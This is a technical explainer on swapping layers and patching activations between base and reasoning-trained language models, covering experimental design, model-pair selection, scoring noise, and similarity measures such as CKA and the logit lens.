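# Swapping layers and patching activations between base and reasoning language models

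## What is exchanged between the two models, and what an exchange can show

Developers make a reasoning-trained language model by taking a base model, which has learned to predict the next piece of text over a very large body of writing, and training it further to write out a long solution before it answers. The further training changes the network's weights but not its architecture, so every layer of the base model has a counterpart of the same shape in the reasoning-trained model. A researcher can therefore transfer a layer, or the intermediate results it computes, from one model to the other and count how many mathematics problems the combined model answers correctly. Researchers use these experiments to try to find which parts of the network are responsible for the improvement in reasoning, and whether those parts are concentrated at a particular depth.

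### Inside a 32-layer model

The smallest model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 family, has 32 layers and about eight billion weights. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 128,000, and a lookup table turns each token into a vector of 4,096 numbers. As the vector passes through the layers, each layer computes something from it and adds the result back rather than replacing it. The vector at any token position is therefore a running total of everything the layers below have contributed, called the residual stream.

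A layer makes two such additions. In the notation that Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, use for models of this type, with z for the residual stream:

z′ = z + Attn(Norm(z))

z″ = z′ + MLP(Norm(z′))

Norm is normalisation, which rescales the vector to a standard size before a module processes it. Attn is attention, the only step that moves information from one token position to another. It consists of 32 parallel heads. Each head computes a query from the current position and compares it with a key from each position up to and including that one. The head then averages the positions' value vectors, giving more weight to those whose keys match the query better. The average is 128 numbers long, and a matrix called the output projection turns it back into 4,096 numbers to add to the stream. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each position separately, expanding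 the 4,096 numbers to 14,336 hidden units and compressing them back to 4,096. Most of the layer's weights are in the MLP, which has about 176 million, compared with 42 million for attention.

After layer 32, the output head converts the vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model uses these scores to pick a token, appends it to the text and runs again. A solution of 10,000 tokens takes 10,000 passes, each with all the earlier output as input, so a small change at one layer acts thousands of times in one answer.

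### From base model to reasoning-trained model

There are two main ways of making a reasoning-trained model. The first is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the final answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek applied it directly to a base model. As DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes the procedure, the model under training generated 16 solutions to each problem, and a program gave each a reward r for a correct answer in the required format. The training signal for solution i compares it with the other solutions in its group:

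Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training makes above-average solutions more probable and below-average ones less probable. If all 16 solutions to a problem get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that problem. The reward ignores the intermediate steps, so nobody has to show the model examples of good working. During training, accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the solutions grew steadily longer. They began to include checks of earlier steps and new attempts by another method, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more common.

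The other way is distillation, which here means supervised training in which a smaller model learns to predict, token by token, solutions written by a stronger reasoning model. One such model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, learned from 800,000 samples of DeepSeek-R1's output, according to *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026). Its responses average around 4,000 tokens on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and around 13,000 on the 2025 AIME. Developers also combine the two methods, usually with distillation or other supervised training first. Researchers dispute whether this training creates new ability or brings out what the base model already had.

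Many experiments involve a third model, the instruction-tuned model. Developers train it from the same base model on example dialogues, and often on preferences between answers, so that it reliably follows instructions. A base model can fail a test merely because it strays from the question or the answer format. For this reason, Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026) put reasoning-trained layers into instruction-tuned models in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*.

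### Why the parts fit

Swapping layers between two models takes more than matching matrix shapes. If two teams trained the Llama architecture from separate random starting weights, every matrix in one model would have a counterpart of the same size in the other. But moving a layer between them would produce gibberish, because nothing in training made the two models store the same information in the same coordinates.

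The hidden units of an MLP can be reordered without changing what the network computes, as long as the matrices on either side are reordered to match. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) counts (n!)ᴸ equivalent arrangements of the weights for a network with L hidden layers of n units each. Attention has a similar freedom. *Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment* (2026) notes that multiplying a head's query matrix by R and its key matrix by the inverse transpose of R leaves their combined effect unchanged. How much this matters in a swap depends on which weights are moved. A whole layer keeps its internal numbering, so only its residual stream coordinates have to match the host model's. If a head's query weights are moved without its key weights, the coordinates inside the head have to match as well.

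A common starting point mostly keeps the two models' internal coordinates matched. Further training moves the weights a fairly short way from their pretrained values, and Song and Zheng argue that each hidden unit keeps the role that pretraining gave it. The two models then tend to sit in one "loss basin", meaning that every model on the straight line between their weights still works. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) found that image classifiers trained from the same pretrained weights shared a basin and had similar features, while those trained from random starts did neither. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus et al., 2025) found low-error straight paths between separately trained GPT-2 language models after aligning their internal coordinates.

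How well the parts of two models fit together is a matter of degree. Song and Zheng give a bound on the damage from averaging two models. The bound grows with the square of the distance between their weights, so heavier training makes the parts fit less well. No comparable guarantee covers swapping a layer. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) joined the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another with no adapter in between, and tested the fit by comparing the two checkpoints' activations and measuring how well the joined models still predicted ordinary text.

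### Grafting weights and patching activations

A graft copies weights from one model (the donor) into the other (the host). For example, the experimenter might overwrite layers 13 to 20 of the host with the same layers from the donor, with no training afterwards. In the 32-layer picture, this copies about 1.7 billion weights. The resulting hybrid model can run on any problem without the donor, and its grafted layers compute from the residual stream produced by the host's layers 1 to 12.

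A graft can be as small as a single attention head. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) used early and late checkpoints from the same training run, on a task in which the model must choose which of two names correctly completes a sentence. Copying one head's late weights into the early checkpoint recovered 35 to 68% of the eventual improvement in the score gap between the names, depending on model size. In the Llama model, however, four heads share each set of keys and values, so grafting these would also alter the neighbouring heads. Sun and colleagues avoided this by grafting only a head's query and output weights.

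Patching copies activations and leaves the weights unchanged. It usually involves one model and two prompts. The experimenter stores an activation from the first prompt and uses it to overwrite the corresponding activation while the model runs on the second. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Shaham and colleagues, 2024) introduced cross-model activation patching, which uses two models and one prompt. Both models process the same tokens, and an activation from the donor replaces the host's activation at the same place. On an object-tracking test, patching the outputs of one group of attention heads was enough to bring Llama-7B up to the level of two fine-tuned versions of itself.

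An activation at layer 20 already contains the effect of every change that training made in layers 1 to 20, while the weights of layer 20 contain only the changes made in that layer. Sun and colleagues argue for exchanging weights for this reason. A module can look decisive under patching because it gathers or amplifies signals from earlier layers, even if training wrote little of the ability into the module itself. When they applied both methods to instruction following, exchanging weights indicated that shallow parts of the network were the likely source of the ability, with attention heads in the middle layers collecting and routing the signal.

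Patching the entire residual stream after layer 16, at every token position, gives the same output as grafting the donor's token table and its first 16 layers. Laubrock relies on this equivalence, and then patches only some positions, which a graft cannot do. In a task that involved judging whether a person or an AI had written a text, patching the states at the positions after the text transferred the effect of further training between checkpoints from the middle layers upward, while patching the states at the text itself did not.

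### Sufficient and necessary

Both operations work in either direction, and the direction determines what the experiment tests. Moving a part from the reasoning-trained model into the weaker one tests whether that part is sufficient to produce the accuracy gain. The usual measure is the recovered share, the fraction of the accuracy gap that the hybrid closes. Moving the weaker model's version into the reasoning-trained model tests whether the part is necessary for the gain. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, make the same distinction for patching between prompts and warn that neither result implies the other.

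Two small circuits based on theirs show why. Suppose reasoning training changed only part A, in layer 12, and part B, in layer 20, and raised the number of problems solved from 40 to 80 out of 100. In the first circuit, either part alone can trigger a check of the arithmetic. In the second, neither part has any effect without the other, because A adds a signal to the residual stream that marks a result as unchecked, and B turns that signal into a higher score for the token "wait".

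| Model | Either part is enough | Both parts must be present |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40 | 40 |
| Base model with A grafted in | 80 | 40 |
| Base model with A and B grafted in | 80 | 80 |
| Reasoning-trained model with the base version of A | 80 | 40 |
| Reasoning-trained model with the base versions of A and B | 40 | 40 |

In the first circuit, A is sufficient but not necessary, because B can take its place. In the second, A is necessary but not sufficient. A researcher who only added parts one at a time would therefore miss the second circuit, and one who only removed them one at a time would miss the first.

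Real models produce both patterns. Lee and colleagues replaced layers 13 to 18 of an instruction-tuned Llama model with the same layers from a medical model derived from it. Accuracy on medical examination questions rose from 63.2% to 69.6%, about two thirds of the way to the medical model's 73.0%. The reverse swap left the medical model's accuracy almost unchanged, at 73.8%. The six layers could therefore carry much of the medical skill into the instruction-tuned model, but the medical model didn't need its own versions of them to keep that skill.

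Hu and colleagues found something close to the second circuit. They trained small add-on modules, made of units that could be switched on separately, to imitate the difference between a base model's MLPs and those of its distilled version. They started with a hybrid that had the reasoning-trained model's attention and the base model's MLPs, and that hardly ever produced the word "wait". Switching on only the units that respond to formatting tokens in the prompt brought the rate to 0.2 per thousand tokens. Switching on only the units that promote words of hesitation brought it to 1.5, and switching on both groups brought it to 8.2.

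Layers can also matter during training but not help when copied into another model. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) studies encoders, which represent text rather than generate it. A period of next-token training improved them. Freezing the lowest eight layers during that period cut the score from 61.6% to 59.3%, which was indistinguishable from the score without next-token training. Yet copying the improved low layers into the unimproved model made it worse, and copying any block of layers recovered at most 35% of the gap. The study attributes this to the higher layers having adapted to the low layers they trained with.

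That mismatch makes a drop in accuracy hard to interpret. If accuracy falls after base layers replace some of a reasoning-trained model's layers, the replaced layers may have held the gain from reasoning training, or the mismatch may simply have damaged the hybrid. A rise in accuracy is better evidence, because a mismatch rarely improves performance on competition problems.

### A few depths or the whole network

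Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, asked whether further training improves a model's mathematics through major changes to its layers or through minor adjustments to a structure the base model already had. They disabled one layer at a time in base, instruction-tuned, distilled and RLVR-trained models. The same layers were critical in all four kinds of model, layers 15 and 18 in the Llama family and layer 23 in the Qwen family. This shows which layers a model needs to solve mathematics problems, but not which layers hold the improvement from training, since a layer can be indispensable in both the base and the trained model and barely differ between them.

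Comparing the two models' weights does not show where their activations differ. Lee and colleagues found that training had changed weights across all the layers, with no peak matching the changes in activations. They measured the activation changes by how each layer's activations relate to the rest of the network, and found them concentrated in a single span covering 15 to 35% of the layers. The weight and activation measures had almost no correlation across layers (a median of −0.014).

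Exchanging layers can distinguish these possibilities because each should produce different scores. If reasoning training works at a few depths, then moving one block of perhaps eight layers into the base model should give it most of the gain, and moving a block of equal size from elsewhere should give it little. If the improvement is spread over the whole network, any eight layers should give only a fraction of the gain, and the score should rise as more layers are moved. A third possibility is that the late layers have learned to use something that only the retrained early layers supply. Then neither half alone would improve the base model much, and restoring base weights in either half of the reasoning model would lose the gain.

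## Choosing the model pair, the problems and the score

Scores can separate these possibilities only if one model was trained directly from the other and the test is large enough to detect a difference of a few points. Published work has not always met the first condition. Nepal and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose base model from the Chinese company Alibaba. According to the *DeepSeek-R1* report, the distilled model was instead trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Alibaba built for mathematics. Differences between the two models Nepal and colleagues compared therefore reflect both distillation and whatever separates the general Qwen model from the mathematical one. This doesn't undermine the finding that layer 23 is critical in both, because that finding is a similarity, but it would make a graft between them much harder to interpret.

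### Checking that one model is the parent of the other

The developer's own statement is the place to start, because second-hand pages can contain mistakes. NVIDIA's *deepseek-ai / deepseek-r1-distill-llama-8b* gives Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the base model, but DeepSeek lists Llama-3.1-8B. A guide to running DeepSeek-R1 on AMD hardware makes the same Qwen2.5-7B substitution as Nepal and colleagues. DeepSeek's list also shows that its 70B Llama model came from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, so its immediate parent is not a base model.

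Swapping layers between two models requires matching tensor shapes, but a match is weak evidence that one model was trained from the other. Hugging Face's *Qwen2.5-Math-7B / config.json* lists 28 layers, a residual stream 3,584 numbers wide, 18,944 hidden units in each MLP, and 28 query heads sharing four sets of keys and values. A configuration file carried over from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, also on Hugging Face, has the same values, so a layer from either model would load into the other without an error. Subtracting the weights is a better test, since a model's weights should be closer to those of its true parent than to those of any other candidate of the same shape.

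The two files do differ in how they encode position. Models of this type use rotary position encoding (RoPE). Before attention compares a query with a key, it rotates both by angles that grow with their positions, so that the comparison depends on the distance between them. A head's 128 numbers form 64 pairs, and at position m pair i turns by

angle = m × b^(−2i/128)

The constant b, called the RoPE base, is 10,000 in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 1,000,000 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For pair 32, the rotations of two tokens 100 positions apart differ by 1 radian in the mathematical model and by 0.1 radian in the general one. Because b is a setting and not a weight, a graft leaves the host's value in place, and the grafted heads receive different angles from those they were trained with.

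A reasoning model can also differ in configuration from the base model it was trained from. Before training *OpenR1 Distill 7B*, an open reproduction of DeepSeek's distilled model, Hugging Face raised the RoPE base of Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 300,000 to allow training on texts of 32,000 tokens. DeepSeek appears to have kept the value at 10,000, judging by the configuration of a third-party model built on its 7B Qwen distillation. The configuration of an instruction-tuned host also needs checking because, according to PyTorch's *qwen2_5_7b_base* documentation, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 have slightly different architectures at most sizes.

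DeepSeek also made small changes to the tokenizers of its distilled models, according to the model card quoted in DEV.co's *deepseek r1 distill qwen 7b*. The experimenter should encode the test problems with both tokenizers and compare the token IDs one by one, including those of the special markers that open a user's turn or thinking. If the child uses an ID that the parent never used, the host's lookup table may hold an untrained vector for it.

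After rescaling a vector, each Norm step multiplies every number in it by a learned normalisation weight. A module trained with one set of these weights gets differently scaled input when it is placed behind another set. A whole-layer graft includes the layer's own Norm weights, but a graft of single modules doesn't, and both keep the host's final Norm before the output head. Shao and Wu (2025), in *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?*, suspected such a mismatch when a graft that had helped a small model did little for larger ones.

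### Pairs in common use

The training details below for the distilled models come from the DeepSeek-R1 report. Lee and colleagues provide the details for OLMo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, and Ministral 3, from the company Mistral.

| Base model | Reasoning-trained model | Layers | Training the child had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 28 | Distillation: two to three passes over 800,000 samples |
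| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32 | Distillation on the same samples, at a lower learning rate |
| Ministral 3 Base (3B, 8B, 14B) | Ministral 3 Reasoning | 26, 34, 40 | Supervised training, then reinforcement learning and preference optimisation |
| OLMo 3 7B | OLMo 3 7B Think-SFT | 32 | Supervised training, with checkpoints from step 1,000 onward |
| Qwen3, thinking off | Qwen3, thinking on | Same model | None: a switch in the prompt |

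The OLMo checkpoints let an experimenter follow one model through training and graft from any stage. After the supervised stage, OLMo's developers used preference optimisation and then reinforcement learning, so an experimenter can study each method separately. The two distilled models in the table don't allow this comparison, because DeepSeek gave them only supervised training.

Each of the original Qwen3 models uses one set of weights for both long reasoning and direct answers, so swapping layers between the two modes would replace each layer with itself. Patching still works because the activations differ between modes. But the two prompts differ by the tokens that select the mode, so the experimenter has to align the positions manually.

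### Which model should receive the graft

The base model seems the natural host because the donor differs from it only by the training under study. However, PaddleNLP's copy of Qwen's model card says the base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, is meant for text completion and prompts with worked examples, while the instruction-tuned version is meant for chat. A test that asks for a boxed final answer is closer to chat.

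Suppose a base model works out the right answer to 50 of 100 problems but boxes it for only 35 of them, and the scoring program counts only boxed answers. A graft that merely taught the model to box its answers would raise the score from 35 to 50, which would look like a gain in reasoning even though the model solved no new problems.

An instruction-tuned host, which Lee and colleagues used in their main experiments, reduces this risk but has a cost. The donor and the host are now siblings, and the difference between their weights is

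donor − host = (donor − base) − (host − base)

A graft therefore replaces the instruction tuning at the chosen layers with reasoning training, so a drop in accuracy may come from losing the instruction tuning. Any gain is on top of the mathematical ability the host already had from its developers' training, which can be considerable. The 14B Ministral host solved 92% of 413 competition problems before any graft.

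In their OLMo experiment, Lee and colleagues went back to a base host because every checkpoint descends from it. The host had not been trained on a chat format, so they gave it a plain-text prompt that ended with a cue for the solution. It solved about 40% of MATH-87, their 87-problem subset of MATH-500. The safest design uses both kinds of host and adds a base-model run with a few worked examples in the prompt, so that the host can follow the answer format before it receives any weights.

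### The recovered share

The recovered share has a simple formula:

recovered share = (hybrid − host) / (donor − host)

All three terms are accuracies on the same problems with the same settings. In an experiment by Shao and Wu with 1.5-billion-weight models, the host solved the equivalent of 2 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, the hybrid 6 and the donor 7. The recovered share is (6 − 2) / (7 − 2), or 80%. Because the gap between host and donor is only five problems, the share would have been 100% if the hybrid had solved one more problem and 60% if it had solved one fewer.

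The formula breaks down when the donor and host are nearly equal. The accuracies below are from Lee and colleagues, on the 413 MATH-500 problems they did not use to choose the layers.

| Model family | Host | Hybrid | Donor | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 50.1% | 53.8% | 86.0% | 10% |
| Ministral 3B | 85.5% | 88.6% | 87.9% | 129% |
| Ministral 8B | 89.6% | 90.3% | 86.2% | −21% |
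| Ministral 14B | 92.0% | 91.0% | 90.6% | 71% |

The 14B graft lowered accuracy but has a recovered share of 71%, because its donor scored even lower. The 8B graft raised accuracy but has a negative share, because its donor scored below the host. Only the Llama share can be read as the fraction of the donor's lead that the graft recovered. A recovered share is worth quoting when the donor leads the host by several times the measurement error. Otherwise, the change in percentage points is less misleading.

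### How noisy 30 problems are

If a model solves a fraction p of n problems, with one attempt at each, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 30 AIME problems at 40% accuracy this is

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 30) = 0.089

or 8.9 percentage points. A 95% interval runs from about 22% to 58%. Two models tested on separate sets of this size would have to differ by some 25 points before the difference stood out from chance. At 80% accuracy the standard error is 4.3 points on 87 problems and 1.8 points on 500.

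Many experimenters sample several solutions to each problem and average them. DeepSeek used 64 per AIME problem, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, after finding that always taking the likeliest token led to more repetition and made scores vary widely between checkpoints. Repeated sampling helps with only one of two sources of error. If pᵢ is the model's chance of solving problem i, and it makes k attempts at each, then

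variance of the score = Var(pᵢ)/n + mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/(nk)

The left-hand term comes from which problems happen to be in the test, and k does not appear in it. Take a model that always solves 7 of the 30 problems, solves 10 of them half the time and never solves the other 13. Its average is 40%, and its standard errors, in percentage points, are these:

| Attempts per problem | From generation | From the choice of problems | Total |
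|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 | 7.2 | 8.9 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 7.2 | 7.7 |
| 64 | 0.7 | 7.2 | 7.3 |

Sampling 64 attempts per problem measures the model's accuracy on these 30 problems precisely, but gives little information about how it would do on another 30. That matters for a claim that reasoning happens at a certain depth, because such a claim is meant to hold beyond one year's AIME.

Lee and colleagues ran their main tests three times on the same problems, so their intervals reflect variation in generation but not in the choice of problems. This can make the results look too precise. For example, the ungrafted 14B Qwen host solved 17 of 120 AIME 2024 attempts in every run, which gives an interval from 14.2% to 14.2%. For their medical tests, they resampled the 1,273 questions instead, so those intervals do reflect the choice of questions.

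Generation noise is large enough to make a single run misleading. The OLMo base host solved 30, 39 and 35 of the same 87 problems in three runs that differed only in random seed. A graft into the 14B Qwen host gained 14.9 points on those 87 problems in one run, but averaged a gain of 3.8 points over three other runs and gained 2.2 points on the 413 held-out problems.

A larger test would help, but its problems also have to suit the models. The Llama instruction-tuned host solved under 1% of AIME 2025 attempts, so no graft could measurably lower its score there. The age of the problems also matters. DeepSeek removed training texts that shared ten-word sequences with test questions, but acknowledges that this misses paraphrases and that tests released before 2024 may have leaked into training. The MATH problems date from 2021, so they may be affected. Any problems used to pick the layers should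 be left out of the final score.

### Counting fixed and broken problems

The donor, host and hybrid all attempt the same problems, so counting the problems that the graft fixed (wrong before, right after) and those it broke is more informative than comparing two average scores. If the graft made no real difference, each changed problem would be equally likely to be fixed or broken, and the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of about √(fixed + broken).

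When two grafts each gain ten problems out of 200, their accuracies are identical, but the evidence for an improvement is much stronger for the one that changes fewer outcomes. If a graft fixes 12 problems and breaks 2, its net gain is 2.7 standard deviations from zero. If it fixes 40 and breaks 30, its net gain is only 1.2 standard deviations from zero.

The paired count also reveals damage that overall accuracy can miss. Lee and colleagues grafted eight reasoning layers into a medical model. At one position, the graft fixed 134 answers and broke 134, so medical accuracy did not change. Retention, the share of previously solved problems that the hybrid still solves, was 86% at that position and 91% at another.

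Retention needs a baseline because a model can fail by chance on a problem it solved before. The model in the table above solves 12 problems on an average run. On a second run it would again solve the 7 it always solves and, on average, 2.5 of the 5 it solved by luck, so its retention against itself is about 79% with no graft. To account for this, one can rerun the untouched host or compare grafts of the same width at different depths, as Lee and colleagues did. They also reduced the noise by counting an AIME problem as solved only if at least two of four attempts were right. Retention is still unreliable for weak hosts and undefined for a host that solved nothing.

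### Settings to fix before the first run

A token limit penalises the donor, which writes longer solutions, and any hybrid that resembles it. DeepSeek allowed 32,768 tokens, Lee and colleagues 16,384 and Nepal and colleagues 8,000. Lee and colleagues had to stop the 7B Qwen models at 4,096 tokens, about a third of the donor's average length on the 2025 AIME, because the host has a short context. A low score under such a limit may only mean that the model ran out of tokens. The experimenter should decide in advance how to count unfinished answers, and report how many there were for each model.

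Prompts need the same care. Nepal and colleagues worded the prompt differently for each Llama variant, and the base model's version did not ask for a boxed answer. Lee and colleagues collected some donor solutions using their own instruction in place of the default one, which tells Ministral's reasoning models to write a thinking draft first. A donor given an unfamiliar prompt may score below its real ability, which shrinks the denominator of the recovered share. One workable rule is to measure the donor with the prompt its developers recommend and to use the same host prompt before and after the graft.

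Answer extraction can create or hide a gain on its own. Lee and colleagues combined a verdict from GPT-4.1 mini with a program that looked for the last boxed answer, or else a stated answer near the end. When the two disagreed, GPT-5 decided, and it could accept a correct answer written in ordinary prose. An easy check is to score every response under both a strict rule and a lenient one. If a graft helps only under the strict rule, it has probably improved the formatting.

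Results should include response length alongside accuracy, not in place of it. The longest responses in Shao and Wu's experiment, averaging 15,532 tokens, came from a hybrid that solved no problems and repeated the same few words. Lee and colleagues tested the effect of length separately. Whenever the ungrafted host stopped early, they appended the word "Wait" to make it continue, up to a target length set beforehand from earlier grafted runs. If a graft does no better than this, it may have done little more than make the host write longer responses.

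## Measuring where the two models' computations diverge across depth

A 32-layer model contains 528 blocks of consecutive layers, and testing one properly requires generating hundreds of long solutions. Comparing the unmodified models takes much less compute. The experimenter runs both on the same text, measures how far apart their activations are at each layer, and looks for the depths where they differ most. This can suggest where to graft, but it can't show whether a difference affects accuracy.

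### Running both models on the same tokens

If each model writes its own solution, the two texts soon differ, and the activations then differ because the words do. The comparison therefore needs a fixed text:

1. Encode a set of problems and written solutions once, and give both models the same token IDs.
2. Run each model over the whole text in a single pass, without letting it generate anything. At every position, both models have then read the same preceding tokens.
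3. Save the residual stream after each layer. With N token positions and a stream 4,096 numbers wide, this gives an N × 4,096 matrix per layer for each model.
4. Score each pair of matching layers and plot the scores against depth.

The choice of text affects the result, because a reasoning-trained model's solutions contain checks and restarts that its base model rarely writes. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?*, used solutions from a third model, Qwen3-32B, to avoid favouring either model. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), the base model wrote 16 solutions to each of 60 AIME problems, and a version trained with reinforcement learning then computed its own next-token probabilities at every position in those solutions.

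That experiment also tested whether the 10% of positions where the two models' predictions differed most could be identified from the base model alone. The base model's confidence was enough to rank a high-difference position above an ordinary one up to 98% of the time. Averaging over the whole text can dilute a difference that is concentrated where the base model is unsure, so it makes sense to score those positions separately as well.

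An activation carries the effects of training in earlier layers, so a difference at layer 20 may have begun at layer 5. Comparing the output of each attention or MLP module only partly solves this, since an unchanged module gives a different output when its input has changed. A plot of these differences against depth therefore shows where the models' activations differ, which may be well after the layers that training altered.

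### Comparing arrangements with CKA

The usual similarity score is linear centered kernel alignment (CKA). Let X and Y be the two models' activation matrices at one layer, with one row per token and each column shifted to average zero. Then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is 1 when the tokens have the same arrangement relative to one another in both models, and 0 when the two sets of activations have no linear relationship.

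A toy case with four tokens and a stream two numbers wide shows what CKA detects and what it ignores.

| Token | Base model | Rotated and tripled | Second number tripled | B and C exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (0, 3) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| B | (−1, 0) | (0, −3) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| C | (0, 1) | (−3, 0) | (0, 3) | (−1, 0) |
| D | (0, −1) | (3, 0) | (0, −3) | (0, −1) |
| CKA with base | | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.50 |

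For the stretched version, YᵀX has 2 and 6 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the numerator is 4 + 36 = 40. The denominator is √8 × √328 = 51.2, so the score is 40 / 51.2 = 0.78. The rotated version scores 1 even though every number in it has changed, because rotating all the points together or scaling them all equally preserves their arrangement.

CKA's invariance to rotation is useful for comparing unrelated models, whose coordinates need not match. It is a problem for grafting, because a layer from the rotated model would read the wrong coordinates in the base model's residual stream, and CKA would not detect the mismatch.

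Chan and colleagues addressed this gap with a second measurement. They used orthogonal Procrustes analysis to find the rotation that best maps one model's activations onto the other's, then scored how much that rotation mixes the coordinates. A score of 1 means each coordinate in one model corresponds to a single coordinate in the other, and a score near 0 means each corresponds to a blend of very many.

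### Distilled pairs and RL-trained pairs

Chan and colleagues applied these measurements at every layer to one distilled pair and several pairs trained with RLVR. CKA stayed high in the RLVR pairs but fell much lower in the distilled pair. They show CKA only as heatmaps, without numerical values, but they give figures for a stricter test of local arrangement. For each token, they listed the k tokens with the most similar activations in each model, then divided the number of tokens on both lists by the number on at least one. The scores below are averages over all layers.

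| Pair | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation: Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.132 |
| RLVR: R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B to Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B | 0.455 | 0.484 | 0.577 |

The distilled model kept one or two of a token's ten nearest neighbours, while the RLVR model kept six or seven.

The RLVR pair starts from a distilled reasoning model, so the table compares turning a mathematical base model into a reasoning model with giving an existing reasoning model more training. Chan and colleagues also didn't match the amount of training, so the gap could come from how far each method moved the weights rather than from the method itself.

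The coordinate-mixing scores for RLVR models trained from ordinary base models support the same distinction. On mathematical solutions, the distilled pair scored 0.11, while Qwen2.5-7B paired with a version trained with reinforcement learning scored 0.63, and a similar 1.5B pair scored 0.95. The exception is the Nemotron model in the table, which had unusually long RLVR training. It scored 0.16 on mathematics, close to the distilled pair, but 0.83 on general examination questions, where the distilled pair scored 0.22. Long reinforcement learning can apparently shift the coordinates substantially on the kind of text it trained on.

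Chan and colleagues then trained a simple linear classifier to recognise news topics from one model's activations, and applied it unchanged to the other's. The classifier transferred better within the RLVR pair than within the distilled pair. A grafted layer also has to work with activations from a model it wasn't trained with, so grafts should fit more easily within lightly trained RLVR pairs. However, most pairs commonly used for grafting are distilled.

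Results also depend on the subject of the text, so a depth profile from one kind of text may not hold for another. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) compared activations before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The layers stayed stable on inputs like the training problems, but the early and middle layers drifted substantially on inputs about using external tools such as a calculator.

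### Reading intermediate layers through the output head

CKA measures whether the arrangement of the activations has changed, but gives no indication of what the change means for the next token. The logit lens does. The residual stream has the same width at every layer, so the output head can process an intermediate state as if it were the final one:

pₗ = softmax(W · Norm(hₗ))

Here hₗ is the residual stream after layer l, Norm is the model's final normalisation, W is the output head's matrix, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. At the last layer, the formula should reproduce the model's output. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), which studies why telling a model to avoid a word can backfire, checked this for every prompt. A mismatch usually means the code applied the final normalisation twice or left it out.

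To compare two models, the experimenter takes both readings at the same layer and position and computes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them:

KLₗ = Σ p_base · log(p_base / p_reasoning)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose that only three tokens have any probability at some layer. The base model's reading gives "so" 0.70, "then" 0.20 and "wait" 0.10, and the reasoning model's gives them 0.45, 0.20 and 0.35. The divergence is

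0.70 × log(0.70/0.45) + 0.20 × log(1) + 0.10 × log(0.10/0.35) = 0.18

Comparing only the top tokens would show no difference, because "so" ranks first in both readings. Reversing the order of the two models in the formula gives 0.24, so researchers have to state which direction they used.

The experimenter also has to choose an output head. If each model uses its own, the last layer gives the true divergence between the models' predictions, but the result at every layer mixes differences in the residual streams with differences in the heads. Using the base model's head and final normalisation for both models removes the differences due to the heads. If the two methods gave very different results, that would mean training had changed the readout.

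### Why early readings are unreliable

Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* that the lens treats the layers above l as if they would add nothing. This is roughly true near the top of the network but badly wrong near the bottom. They gave models short stories about families and asked how two people were related. In models of up to 14 billion weights, the lens began to produce family words only about two thirds of the way up. In the 28-layer model in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, the target word's probability stayed near zero through layer 21. In earlier layers like these, the two models' readings can be mostly unrelated tokens, so the divergence between them means little, whether it is large or small.

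The lens can also miss an early difference. In the two-part circuit described earlier, the mark that part A adds in layer 12 may not favour any token, in which case the lens would not show it. The divergence would then appear only at layer 20, where part B turns the mark into a higher score for "wait".

A late divergence between a base model and a reasoning model could also reflect differences in how they format their answers. On the longest family stories, the lens found the right answer in the middle layers of Phi-4-Reasoning, Microsoft's reasoning-trained model, up to 50% of the time, but in the final layer only 10% of the time. The final layer often gave a blank line to fill in instead. Curth and colleagues think this may be partly because their prompts lacked the format the model was trained on.

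One remedy for the early distortion is the tuned lens, which passes each layer's state through a learned map, Aₗhₗ + bₗ, before the output head. Training adjusts the matrix Aₗ and the vector bₗ so that the reading matches the model's final output as closely as possible, which compensates for what later layers usually do. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of using open models to explain closed ones, repeated its analysis with tuned lenses on 100 prompts and found no sign that the choice of lens had much effect. Curth and colleagues preferred the plain lens because they wanted to know how close each state was to a readable answer, not how later layers would change it.

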